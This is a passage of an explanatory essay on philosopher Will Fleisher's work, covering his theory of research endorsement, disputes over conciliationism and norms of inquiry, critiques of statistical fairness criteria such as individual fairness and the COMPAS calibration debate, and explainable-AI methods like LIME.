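# Will Fleisher: From the Theory of Knowledge to the Ethics of AI

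## Training in epistemology and the theory of endorsement

Will Fleisher is a philosopher at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, who works on epistemology and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He came to AI from epistemology, and his questions about it are largely epistemological. He asks what a statistical test can establish about whether an algorithm is fair, whether a simplified account of a system lets anyone understand it, and what AI developers lose when they stop disagreeing with one another. These questions are still disputed, and older work on how scientists should weigh evidence and commit to theories is relevant to them.

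According to his curriculum vitae, Fleisher earned a BA in philosophy and history at Miami University in 2006, an MA in philosophy at Virginia Tech in 2011 and a PhD at Rutgers University in October 2018. He held a McDonnell fellowship in the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology Program at Washington University in St. Louis from September 2018 to June 2020, and was then a research fellow in computer science at Northeastern University for two years. Since August 2022 he has been an assistant professor of philosophy at Georgetown and a research assistant professor in its Center for Digital Ethics. A 2026 speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance, *Dr. Will Fleisher*, lists continuing research in the epistemology of inquiry alongside his work on machine learning.

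Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, evidence and rational belief. Epistemologists ask when a person is justified in believing something and how much confidence the evidence supports. They usually distinguish full belief, which is taking something to be true, from credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

Much of Fleisher's later work concerns classifiers, which are programs, usually trained on data, that assign a label or score to each case. A bank might train one on the records of past borrowers. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores match, as closely as possible, who repaid and who defaulted. The program then scores new applicants. Nobody writes the rule it applies. There may be millions of internal numbers, and none of them need correspond to a reason a loan officer would recognise. The result can be a black box, a system whose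 workings are opaque to its users and often to its developers.

Fleisher's dissertation, *Endorsement and Inquiry* (2018), consists of four self-contained papers about human researchers. Its co-chairs were Ernest Sosa, who treats knowledge as a kind of successful performance, and Branden Fitelson, who works on probability and the coherence of beliefs. In all four papers, Fleisher objects that standard theories of rationality wrongly count good researchers as irrational. Two papers develop the idea of endorsement. Another argues that researchers' credences are compartmentalised by project, and the last argues that character virtues belong in epistemology because they help inquiry.

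### Commitment without belief

Researchers at the edge of a field defend their theories for years while colleagues with the same evidence and training reject them. Disagreement from an equally informed person is some reason to doubt one's own judgment. Most proposed theories have also turned out false, and the evidence at a research frontier tends to fit more than one of the surviving candidates. It therefore looks irrational for most researchers to believe their own theories. Yet a field would be worse off if everyone in it drew that conclusion and stopped defending their theories.

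Fleisher illustrates the puzzle in *Rational Endorsement* (2018) with an invented entomologist, Ellie, who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright wings warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the colours and polarised light are signals between moths. Nobody has yet done the behavioural studies, and Ellie finds the warning theory more probable. But hardly anyone is working on the signalling hypothesis, so she takes it up. She publishes in its favour, answers objections, and sometimes asserts outright that it is true, though away from work she admits she does not believe it.

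Ellie seems to be doing her job well. Fleisher's name for her attitude is endorsement, and he gives it seven conditions. A researcher endorses a proposition, within a particular field, only if she:

1. is disposed to assert it there, or to express commitment to it in some other way;
2. takes herself to have a duty to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. plans her research partly around it;
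5. stays committed to it resiliently, even when strong evidence turns up against it;
6. regards it as a live option, meaning that she does not know it to be false;
7. aims, in endorsing it, to promote healthy inquiry.

Fleisher loosened these conditions in later papers. By 2021 he was calling them characteristic markers, and in the newest version he says only that they typically hold. This is sensible, since many real advocates would fail one or two of them. But it means that endorsement differs from belief mainly in how much contrary evidence it can survive and what kinds of reason support it.

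It is irrational to believe a claim one thinks more likely false than true, even if believing it would benefit science. Fleisher does not apply this limit to endorsement, which he compares to guessing, where one hopes to be right without much expecting to be. Evidence still counts in deciding what to endorse, but so do "extrinsic epistemic reasons", considerations that help people get at the truth without being signs that the theory in question is true. Testability is an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel. Most testable theories are false, but testing one is informative whatever the result.

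The main extrinsic reason is the division of labour. Suppose theory A has an 80 per cent chance of being true and theory B a 20 per cent chance. If every researcher works on A because it is likelier, nobody will be working on B if A is false. Michael Strevens, building on Philip Kitcher, gives each project a success function s(n), the probability that it succeeds with n people working on it. A community of N researchers does best by assigning n of them to the first project so as to maximise s₁(n) + s₂(N − n). A newcomer's marginal contribution to the first project is s₁(n + 1) − s₁(n), which shrinks as more people join. Suppose the first person on A would add 40 percentage points to its chance of success, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5, while the first person on B would add 10. The fourth recruit would then contribute more by working on B, even though A is four times as likely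 to be true.

Kitcher and Strevens relied on ambition to get the fourth recruit there. Science gives the credit to whoever is first, so an uncrowded project is a decent bet for someone who wants fame. Fleisher thinks a researcher who cares only about the truth should be able to make the same choice and count as rational. He therefore builds marginal contribution into the researcher's epistemic utility function u, which ranks outcomes by their value to inquiry, and has her choose the endorsement with the highest expected value:

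EV(Aₐ) = Σ P(Sᵢ | Aₐ) · u(Aₐ & Sᵢ)

Here Aₐ is the act of endorsing theory a, and the sum runs over the possible states of the world Sᵢ. The first three constraints on u, which come from Patrick Maher, are a preference for truth, a preference for informative theories, and a bar on contradictions. Under the fourth, utility rises with marginal contribution. Under the fifth, which Fleisher calls Inertia, a theory is much more valuable to endorse if one has already endorsed it.

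Inertia is a stipulation that reproduces the stubbornness of good researchers without explaining why that much stubbornness is rational, and the formalism doesn't determine how much would be too much. The explanation has to come from outside the mathematics. Fleisher's is that objections sometimes turn out to be misleading, so dropping a costly research program at the first one is wasteful.

He also cites psychological experiments in which groups that start out disagreeing reason better, and a study by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt of the dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some paleoanthropologists assign the skeletons to a new human species, and others to modern humans with a disease. De Cruz and De Smedt found that the dispute drove both camps to collect new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. This is good support for having committed advocates, but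 not for preferring advocates who merely endorse a theory rather than believe it, because believers would have argued just as productively. Endorsement adds an account on which the advocates are being reasonable.

A sceptic may wonder why these reasons count as epistemic. Suppose that endorsing theory A would put a researcher in a laboratory next to a good sandwich shop, and that well-fed people think better. Endorsing A would then promote inquiry, but nobody would call the sandwich shop an epistemic reason to endorse it. Fleisher answers with an analogy to chess. If moving a rook would expose a tattoo that frightens the opponent into timid play, the move helps to win, but the tattoo is not a reason for the move by the standards of chess. Research fields likewise have standards for what counts as a reason, and facts about who is working on what meet them, while facts about sandwich shops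 do not. In 2018 he left open where these standards come from.

### Disagreement about disagreement

Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each owes $43, the other $45, and neither has any reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic. Intuitively, both should become less sure. Conciliationism generalises this intuition. It holds that a person who learns that an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence and equal skill in judging it, has a different credence should move their own significantly towards the peer's.

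Conciliationism is difficult to defend because epistemologists disagree about it. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism* (2021), Fleisher imagines Connie, a conciliationist who meets capable opponents and lowers her credence in her own theory to below one half. She now seems obliged to give it up. Adam Elga (who sat on Fleisher's dissertation committee) and Brian Weatherson raised a harder version of the problem, in which Connie becomes more confident in the rival view that people should keep their credences despite disagreement. If she ought to follow whichever theory she finds most credible, she must both lower her credence and leave it unchanged.

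Fleisher contends that each argument needs an extra premise that is not part of conciliationism. The first needs the principle that anyone who would be unjustified in believing a theory must abandon it. The second needs the principle that people must follow the rules of the theory in which they have the highest credence. Both principles are false if endorsement is a rational way to be committed to a theory. Connie endorses conciliationism. Her low credence in it doesn't prevent her from doing so, and the field benefits from having someone defend the view.

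Fleisher accepts that conciliationists therefore should not believe conciliationism, at least until their colleagues accept it. A critic might add that Connie now has no basis for conciliating over the restaurant bill, because endorsement governs only her research. Fleisher replies that she doesn't need the theory for that. Either she or her friend has made a mistake, and she should be less sure of her answer because she has no reason to think the mistake was her friend's. This seems right about the bill, but it leaves the general theory with little use outside academic philosophy. In the wider debate, *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) defends the view against critics who had already declared it a failure.

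### Is endorsement spineless?

Elizabeth Jackson has objected that endorsement is too weak a commitment. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement* (forthcoming), illustrates the objection with a philosopher who asserts a theory of justification in a conference talk and then, over drinks, gives it a 40 per cent chance of being right. Jackson finds this spineless. She thinks people should be prepared to stand by their core convictions in every setting, such as that God exists or that factory farming is wrong, and she finds it implausible that nobody could rationally believe such convictions.

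Fleisher replies that some people have special grounds for discounting the disagreement, perhaps evidence that their opponents are unreliable. They may simply believe their view, and the theory of endorsement does not forbid it. For people without such grounds, it is the disagreement and the poor record of past theories that make belief irrational. Endorsement lets them stand by a view with some courage while staying honest about the odds. He also argues that the conference speaker does not deceive anyone. Researchers expect others to take their word for it when they report evidence, but when they make assertions as advocates, they expect others to argue with them.

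This is a good defence of the conference speaker, but a weaker one of the opponent of factory farming, who acts on the conviction when choosing what to eat as well as when writing papers. Fleisher holds that beliefs and credences, rather than endorsements, should guide conduct outside research, including betting, engineering and advice on public policy. Endorsement therefore can't justify the activism of someone with 40 per cent confidence, and Jackson's worry about core convictions still partly applies there.

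### From theories to inquiry

Fleisher next asked what makes it reasonable to work on a theory, whatever attitude one takes to it. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) starts from a real case. In 1980 physicians agreed that excess stomach acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers. Therapies based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren pursued a bacterial theory anyway, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause infection, an episode Fleisher returns to in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* (2023).

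The balance of evidence was against them when they began, so following the evidence cannot be what made the project rational. Fleisher instead appeals to inquisitive reasons, which he called extrinsic reasons in 2018. An inquisitive reason favours an act because the act will probably help inquiry succeed by means that the standards of inquiry allow. Some of these reasons concern the theory itself, which may be testable or come with an analogy that suggests new predictions, as when physicists pictured gas atoms as billiard balls. Others concern the social situation, for instance when a field is uniting behind one view too early.

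The same fact can be both a reason to pursue a theory and evidence that the theory is false. Almost nobody was working on the bacterial theory of ulcers, which suggested that competent people had judged it hopeless, but also meant that two more researchers could make a large difference. The eventual Nobel Prize makes the account look more convincing, but the argument does not depend on the theory's success, because medicine would still have learned something if the theory had failed its tests.

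Fleisher maintains that inquisitive reasons are epistemic in the same sense as evidence, partly because they apply even to people who do not care about them. He imagines an archaeologist, Archer, who joins the many researchers investigating a Mayan origin for some pottery because the weather is pleasant, when almost nobody is investigating an Inuit origin. Archer can be criticized as an inquirer even though he never wanted the truth. Arianna Falbo, in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023), argues that norms of inquiry are more plausibly practical. She adds that inquiry cannot be the source of every epistemic norm, because irrational beliefs sometimes promote inquiry and rational ones sometimes hinder it. This second point counts little against Fleisher's view, because he has held since 2018 that usefulness to inquiry is no reason to believe anything. The first is a real disagreement,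 and David Thorstad sides with Falbo. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work, Thorstad holds that epistemic norms apply to belief and never to inquiry.

In *Epistemic Practices* (2025), Fleisher gives an account of where the standards come from, which the chess analogy lacked. He proposes that epistemic norms are the internal rules of social practices that aim at things like truth, knowledge and understanding, and that achieve them reliably enough. Oncology, a practice within medicine, is one example. Its members could have settled on somewhat different rules about how much evidence a conclusion needs, but without some shared rules they could not rely on one another's results.

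The model is the practice of promising, as John Rawls described it in 1955. The practice is justified by its usefulness, but someone who owes a debt may not reconsider whether the money would do more good at a charity. Fleisher thinks evidence works the same way. Communities have epistemic practices because these produce true beliefs, but individuals must follow the rules of those practices even when breaking them would produce more true beliefs. He applies this to Viola, an atheist scientist who can win a grant only by coming to believe in God. The grant would lead her to many true beliefs, but that gives her no epistemic reason to believe in God.

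Fleisher also uses the account to address a puzzle from Jane Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), where "zetetic" means concerned with inquiry. Friedman argues that familiar norms of belief conflict with norms of inquiry. Someone searching a ledger for one forged entry has evidence for thousands of trivial beliefs about the other entries, but forming them all would slow the search. Fleisher treats both sorts of norm as rules of epistemic practices and claims that this removes the apparent conflict. The phrase "reliably enough" is important to the account because, without a threshold, astrologers would have genuine epistemic norms of their own. Fleisher concedes that no single threshold suits every field.

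Fleisher also works on collective inquiry with Dunja Šešelja, a philosopher of science whose papers on when a theory is worth pursuing he had cited since 2018. Their article *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2023, shifts the focus from how researchers can help collective inquiry to responsibility for harming it. Fleisher's curriculum vitae also lists talks the two gave with Dan Friedman on responsible fact-checking in science, and a 2025 chapter by all three on expert judgment. The collaboration goes back at least to March 2020, when Fleisher and Šešelja spoke on collective epistemic responsibility at Agnes Scott College, four months before Fleisher joined a college of computer science.

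## The move to computer science and the work on algorithmic fairness

Fleisher's fellowship at Northeastern University in Boston was in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences. His main collaborators there were David Liu and the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad. Eliassi-Rad also wrote a 2021 paper with Fleisher's dissertation co-chair, Branden Fitelson, on conflicts between statistical tests of fairness, a problem that became central to Fleisher's own work.

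A 2021 paper by Liu, Zohair Shafi, Fleisher, Eliassi-Rad and Scott Alfeld describes RAWLSNET, a system that changes the probabilities in a Bayesian network to bring it into line with John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as family income, schooling and employment, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Rawls's principle requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their family background.

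RAWLSNET builds a philosopher's principle of fairness into a model. In his two solo papers on fairness, Fleisher asks whether a formula can define fairness.

### Treating similar people similarly

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed a definition based on the old idea that like cases deserve like treatment. Researchers call it individual fairness. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the condition that must hold for every pair of people x and y:

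D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the system under test. It assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome, and Mx stands for the probabilities it assigns to person x. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and the similarity metric, d, measures how far apart the people themselves are for the purposes of the task. The difference in treatment, D, must be no greater than the difference between the people, d.

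Suppose x and y apply to a college from the same high school, with similar grades and test scores. Y's family is less wealthy, but the college considers wealth irrelevant, so the metric leaves it out and puts the two applicants only .01 apart. The system learned from past admissions and may favor wealthier applicants. It scores x at .9 and y at .7. The gap of .2 is far larger than .01, so the condition fails.

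The condition also rules out some abuses that comparisons between groups don't reveal. A college could vet its white applicants carefully and then pick Black applicants at random until the admission rates matched. Strong Black applicants would then lose places to weaker ones.

Fleisher thinks the condition is useful but denies that it defines fairness. In a case he calls Universal Rejection, a system recommends rejecting every college applicant. Everyone has the same chances, so D is always zero and the condition holds whatever the metric is. Yet applicants who would have done well can rightly complain of unfair treatment. A system that adds an equal, unjustified amount to every defendant's risk score can also satisfy the condition while treating defendants unfairly.

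Two referees suggested that such systems might be unjust, or simply bad, without being unfair. Fleisher replies that justice is fairness on Rawls's influential view, and that on many accounts treatment is fair only if one can justify it to the person who receives it. He adds that no one would correct a rejected applicant who called the policy unfair. Finally, he argues that if the referees were right, individual fairness would matter less to ethics, because a system could satisfy it while doing something clearly wrong.

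In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) defend the view that unfairness always involves a comparison, which supports the referees. If a university rejects someone who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it made a mistake. To show that the rejection was unfair, the applicant needs a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. On this view, Universal Rejection is a very large mistake but not unfair. However, Ben-David and colleagues say they are using "fairness" in a narrow sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds of complaint with little attention to which word fits. Fleisher's last point is his best because it does not depend on what counts as "unfair".

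Other counterexamples do involve comparisons. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) builds on Fleisher's two cases and proves that someone can manipulate a fair scoring system to hurt a chosen group without violating the condition. One method is to reverse part of the scale. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. The manipulator leaves scores below 60 alone, reverses those between 60 and 70 so that 60 stays at 60 and 70 becomes 50, and subtracts 20 from every score above 70. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so the condition still holds. But if most people between 60 and 70 belong to one group, the stronger members of that group now rank below the weaker ones. The condition allows this because it limits only the distance between two scores, not which is higher.

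Applying the condition requires a metric, and Christina Ilvento and others have proposed learning it from people's judgments about who is similar to whom. Averaging over many judges removes random errors but not a bias that most of them share, and Fleisher cites a large psychological literature on biases that people do not know they have. If the judges tend to see a Black and a white applicant with equal records as very different, the condition will permit treating them very differently. He recommends checking the results against group statistics, which can reveal biases that show up only across many decisions.

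Even unbiased judges would have to decide which differences are relevant. Fleisher imagines two universities. In Discriminatory Admissions, a system learns from the decisions of a committee that favoured white applicants. It picks successful students well because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. In Affirmative Action, the university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Each university can write a metric that its own system satisfies. A moral judgment about when it is fair to consider race separates the two cases. Because the metric must include that judgment before anyone can apply the condition, the condition is circular as a definition of fairness.

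Dwork and her colleagues knew that building a metric would require moral judgment, and suggested using the best approximation that society could agree on. Fleisher allows that a metric might still be a useful way to combine such judgments, but he thinks that for some tasks no metric exists, because the values involved have no common scale. In one example, Bridget and Claire have the same grades and SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 1320, which makes her application slightly better, but the committee may reasonably still be unable to choose.

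Because the committee prefers neither woman, Fleisher treats Bridget and Claire as equally far from the ideal applicant, both before and after Claire's retake. But Claire's higher score brought her closer to the ideal while Bridget's distance stayed the same, so the two women cannot have been equally far from it both times. The weak step is inferring equal distance from indecision. A defender of metrics could say that one of the women is closer to the ideal and that the committee does not know which. Fleisher also considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, but a ranking would not record how large the differences between people are.

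Fleisher concludes that whether a system satisfies individual fairness is evidence about whether it is fair, and that developers should use individual fairness alongside group criteria. He cites Binns (2019), who argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two approaches do not fundamentally conflict.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, accepts the objections about biased judges and prior moral judgments and goes further, arguing that having a second algorithm learn the metric doesn't help, because someone would then have to check whether that algorithm was fair. Eva would compare groups instead, using a criterion called base rate tracking. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted property. The criterion requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal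 the gap between their base rates. This avoids judgments of similarity between individuals, but it can't detect when a system swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, because the group's average stays the same. Eva would catch large-scale swaps by adding other group criteria, but those also have problems.

### COMPAS and the conflict between group criteria

The main example in Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, a paper accepted by the journal *Ergo*, is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Judges use the scores in decisions about sentencing and pretrial detention. In the paper's acknowledgments, Fleisher thanks Liu, Shafi and Alfeld for comments and Eliassi-Rad for "repeated readings".

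In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. The overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants. But among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high-risk score. COMPAS therefore violated false positive rate parity, which requires this rate to be the same in each group:

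FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of false positives, people who get a high-risk score but have no new arrest. TN is the number of true negatives, people who get a low-risk score and have no new arrest.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the better test was calibration by group. A given score should go with the same frequency of new arrests in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 0)

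Y = 1 means that the person is arrested again, S is the score, and G is the group. If 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of 7 are arrested again, the condition requires the same percentage for Black defendants with that score. COMPAS roughly satisfies this condition.

An invented example shows why a system cannot satisfy both when base rates differ. Each group has 100 people, and the system sorts them into high and low risk.

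| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 45 | 15 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 5 | 15 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 20 | 60 |

In both groups, 60 per cent of high-risk people and 20 per cent of low-risk people are arrested again, so the system is calibrated. But the base rate is 50 per cent in Group 1 and 30 per cent in Group 2. The false positive rate is 30/50, or 60 per cent, in Group 1 and 10/70, or about 14 per cent, in Group 2. Around 2016, several researchers proved that such conflicts between calibration and equal false positive rates are unavoidable when base rates differ, except in marginal cases such as perfect prediction.

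One response is to drop some of the criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven and argues that only calibration could be necessary for fairness. In Hedden's main case, each person is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin is accurately labeled with its chance of landing heads, and the system predicts heads if the number on the label is above .5.

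Room A has twelve people with coins labelled .75 and eight with coins labelled .125. On average, 10 of the 20 coins land tails, including 3 for which the system predicted heads, so the false positive rate is 3/10. Room B has ten people with coins labelled .6 and ten with coins labelled .4. Again 10 coins land tails on average, but the system predicted heads for 4 of them, so the rate is 4/10. The base rates are equal and nobody in either room has reason to complain, so unequal false positive rates don't have to be unfair.

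Fleisher accepts this and gives a similar case against calibration. A city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. The treatment is cheap and lead in an untreated house could poison a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a score of 10 corresponds to a higher rate of lead in their houses than in white homeowners' houses. This violates both calibration and base rate tracking, but every house gets treated and nobody is wronged.

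A defender of calibration could answer that the city made a fair decision by ignoring prediction. Hedden and Eva both separate the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. Fleisher thinks this separation is a mistake, because whether a system is biased in a way that matters morally depends on its social setting. He discusses a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a risk score wrongly marks more men than women as likely to be violent. The inequality seems harmless in Castro's case, where the score is used to decide who gets free anger management counselling, but it would be serious if the score were used to decide who went to jail.

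### Criteria as evidence

On Fleisher's evidence account, violating a fairness criterion is evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying it is evidence that the system is fair. The evidence is defeasible, meaning further information can outweigh it or show it is irrelevant. Fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt even though murderers can wear gloves and thieves can frame the weapon's owner. Similarly, the coin and lead paint examples show only that the criteria can mislead.

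Whether a criterion counts as evidence depends on the task and on what the evaluators know. Fleisher would have them start with the relevant moral principles and the facts about the social setting, then work out what results a fair system would produce. For example, a credit score meant to help consumers judge whether they can repay a loan should be equally informative for Black and white users, so a failure of calibration would be evidence of unfairness. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a fair score of this kind will have unequal false positive rates. Evaluators should expect that inequality, so it is not evidence of unfairness.

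For COMPAS, by contrast, Fleisher judges that the unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence from calibration, because a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom. But arrest rates also differ between groups in Broward County, so a calibrated score would have had unequal false positive rates there too. By the reasoning of the loan example, the unequal rates should not count against COMPAS. Fleisher answers that the different arrest rates are themselves evidence of injustice, such as biased policing and unequal economic opportunity, and that a system that reproduces them in its scores makes the injustice worse.

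This is convincing as a criticism of the criminal justice system, which Fleisher explicitly includes in what the evidence can be about, but less clearly so as a criticism of the algorithm. Loan repayment rates can also reflect economic injustice, so evaluators need a further moral judgment about when different base rates should count against a system. Needing that judgment doesn't make the evidence account circular, since the account does not claim to define fairness. But two people with the same statistics and different moral views could reach opposite verdicts, and the account would not settle who was right.

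Contextualism is the main rival view. Its defenders, including Michele Loi and colleagues, hold that each criterion is necessary for fairness, but only in certain contexts. In one of their examples, a school predicts which students will drop out without financial help and gives those students cash. They argue that fairness in this case requires equal error rates for Black and white students.

Fleisher agrees that this is the right thing to check. But he argues that if the school deliberately gives extra help to Black students to redress past wrongs, the error rates will differ and the program will still be fair. He also suggests a school that gives cash to everyone. This second case is not a counterexample to false positive rate parity, because every student who did not need the money counts as a false positive, so the rate is 100 per cent in both groups. The first case is enough if one accepts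 affirmative action as fair. A contextualist could reply that a school with a policy of redress is a different context, but would then have to keep adding contexts as new counterexamples appeared. Fleisher calls his arguments preliminary reasons to pursue the evidence account further, a modest claim that fits his work on endorsement.

Developers often train a system to be as accurate as possible while satisfying some fairness criterion. On this account, doing so can improve the evidence of fairness without making the system fairer. For example, developers could make COMPAS satisfy false positive rate parity by raising white defendants' scores, which would leave Black defendants no better off. Fleisher calls this news management and compares it to a practice in one of Terry Pratchett's novels, where people try to become cleverer by having their skulls hammered into the right shape.

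Retraining can remedy bias that comes from the training data. In a 2025 paper, Wang, Bone, Fleisher and five colleagues used fine-tuning, a further round of training, for under-represented subgroups to make disease prediction fairer.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) shares Fleisher's suspicion of treating fairness criteria as constraints and calls them "at best diagnostics". But Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the whole debate has focused too narrowly on disparities between groups. If ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still ask whether a state should jail anyone for a crime they might commit. Assessing harm requires studying the institution that uses the algorithm, including whether people can appeal its decisions.

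For example, vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave much higher scores to the same recording when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would, on average, satisfy false positive rate parity, and on Fleisher's account that would be some evidence that the tool was fair. Fleisher can reply that anyone who knew how the tool worked would disregard this evidence. But applicants usually don't know how a tool works, and a passed bias audit should do little to reassure them.

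## Explainable AI and what it takes to understand a system

A job applicant may not know how a hiring tool works because the vendor keeps its code secret. Publishing the code would help only applicants trained to read it. If the tool is a large neural network, even its developers may be unable to explain why it scored one applicant above another. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) takes these three kinds of opacity from Jenna Burrell and concentrates on the third.

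A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results, and sends a signal onward if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights. Developers can look up every weight, but they often can't tell what a given unit contributes. Even if they could, the features the network relies on might be too complicated for a person to recognise.

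### Why understanding matters

Opacity makes errors harder to find and decisions harder to contest. Fleisher also thinks institutions owe an explanation to anyone who loses a loan, a job or their freedom because of an algorithm. The explanation has to be true and understandable to that person. A bank does not meet this obligation if it cites a low income when its system relied on something else.

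He complicated this argument in a talk at Georgetown in October 2024. He notes in the abstract (Center for Digital Ethics, *Why should we care about understanding AI?*, 2024) that doctors commonly prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, and that some government opacity seems harmless. He still believes people often need to understand a tool before it is permissible to use it, but he thinks the case for understanding AI needs a better account of what the understanding is for.

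In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) use the history of scurvy to show the value of explanation. The British navy began giving its sailors lemons in the 1790s, decades after the surgeon James Lind had shown that they worked. Nobody knew why they worked, so nobody realised that boiling the juice or storing it in copper ruined it. The remedy kept failing until chemists identified vitamin C in the twentieth century. This is a good reason for doctors and engineers to want to understand a reliable tool, since it may stop being reliable. It is less clearly a reason to explain a decision to someone refused a loan, whose claim to an explanation rests on being able to challenge the bank.

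### A definition of understanding

Fleisher adapts an account of understanding from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, which consists of information about the relevant causal patterns. To grasp the explanation, she must accept it and be able to use and manipulate that information. Fleisher also adopts the view that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second across a range of circumstances.

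This is a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand something. Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who has only heard about heat and drought understands to some extent why wildfires have become more frequent, but a climate scientist understands it better.

Fleisher then defines three terms that computer scientists use loosely. A system is "interpretable" or "transparent" to a particular stakeholder if that person can understand it well enough. It is "explainable" to a stakeholder if it comes with an XAI method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision. A decision tree can therefore be transparent to the programmer who wrote it but not to a customer it rejects.

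Under these definitions, publishing a system's code doesn't by itself make the system transparent, so regulators, who usually call such a system transparent, need another word for it. The definitions also don't settle how much understanding is enough. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) offer a way to make that question more precise. They treat understanding as a set of testable abilities, such as predicting a system's output or intervening to change it, and argue that different people need different ones. A rejected job applicant needs to understand a single result, while a developer needs to know how the code produces results in general.

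### How LIME explains a refused loan

Fleisher's main example of an XAI method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It treats the original system as a black box and builds a second, much simpler model of how that system behaves near one input. Suppose a bank's neural network has refused a woman a loan. LIME would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of her application, with slightly different incomes, debts and so on.
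2. It runs each copy through the bank's network and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real application.
4. It fits a linear equation to the scores, so that the equation is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.
5. It reports which features matter most in the equation, usually as a bar chart.

In the simplest version of step 4, LIME chooses the equation g that minimises

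Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered application, f(z) is the score from the bank's network, g(z) is the score from the equation, and π(z) is the weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the applicant scored .42 and the bank lends at .5 or above. In LIME's equation, each extra $1,000 of income adds .02 to the score, each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts .03, and years at her address make no difference. She can work out that paying off $3,000 of debt should raise her score to .51. If the network behaves this way for applications like hers, she meets Fleisher's condition for understanding why the bank refused her.

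LIME also works on images, where it greys out patches to see which ones affect the result. Ribeiro and his colleagues applied it to a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies, and the patches that mattered showed snow. The wolves in the training photographs had stood in snow, and the classifier was using the background to identify them. This is the most persuasive example in the paper, because a developer could confirm the explanation by testing the classifier on a husky in the snow.

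### The rationalization objection

The bank's network does not use LIME's equation. Some critics conclude that methods like LIME produce rationalizations, plausible stories that may have little to do with how the system reached its decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that "Explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, one could use the explanation and throw the original away. Páez quotes her claim and reasoning in *Axe the X in XAI*. Boris Babic and three co-authors, writing about health care in 2021, called the benefits of explainable AI "fool's gold" and the understanding it provides "ersatz".

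Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. The explanation model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different result from the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that XAI explanations do not provide significant understanding. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that the understanding is fake, and it would still mean that the methods fail at their purpose.

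Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME fits a linear equation because a person can follow one, whereas a neural network computes something far more complicated. He also accepts Rudin's point that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the black box unnecessary.

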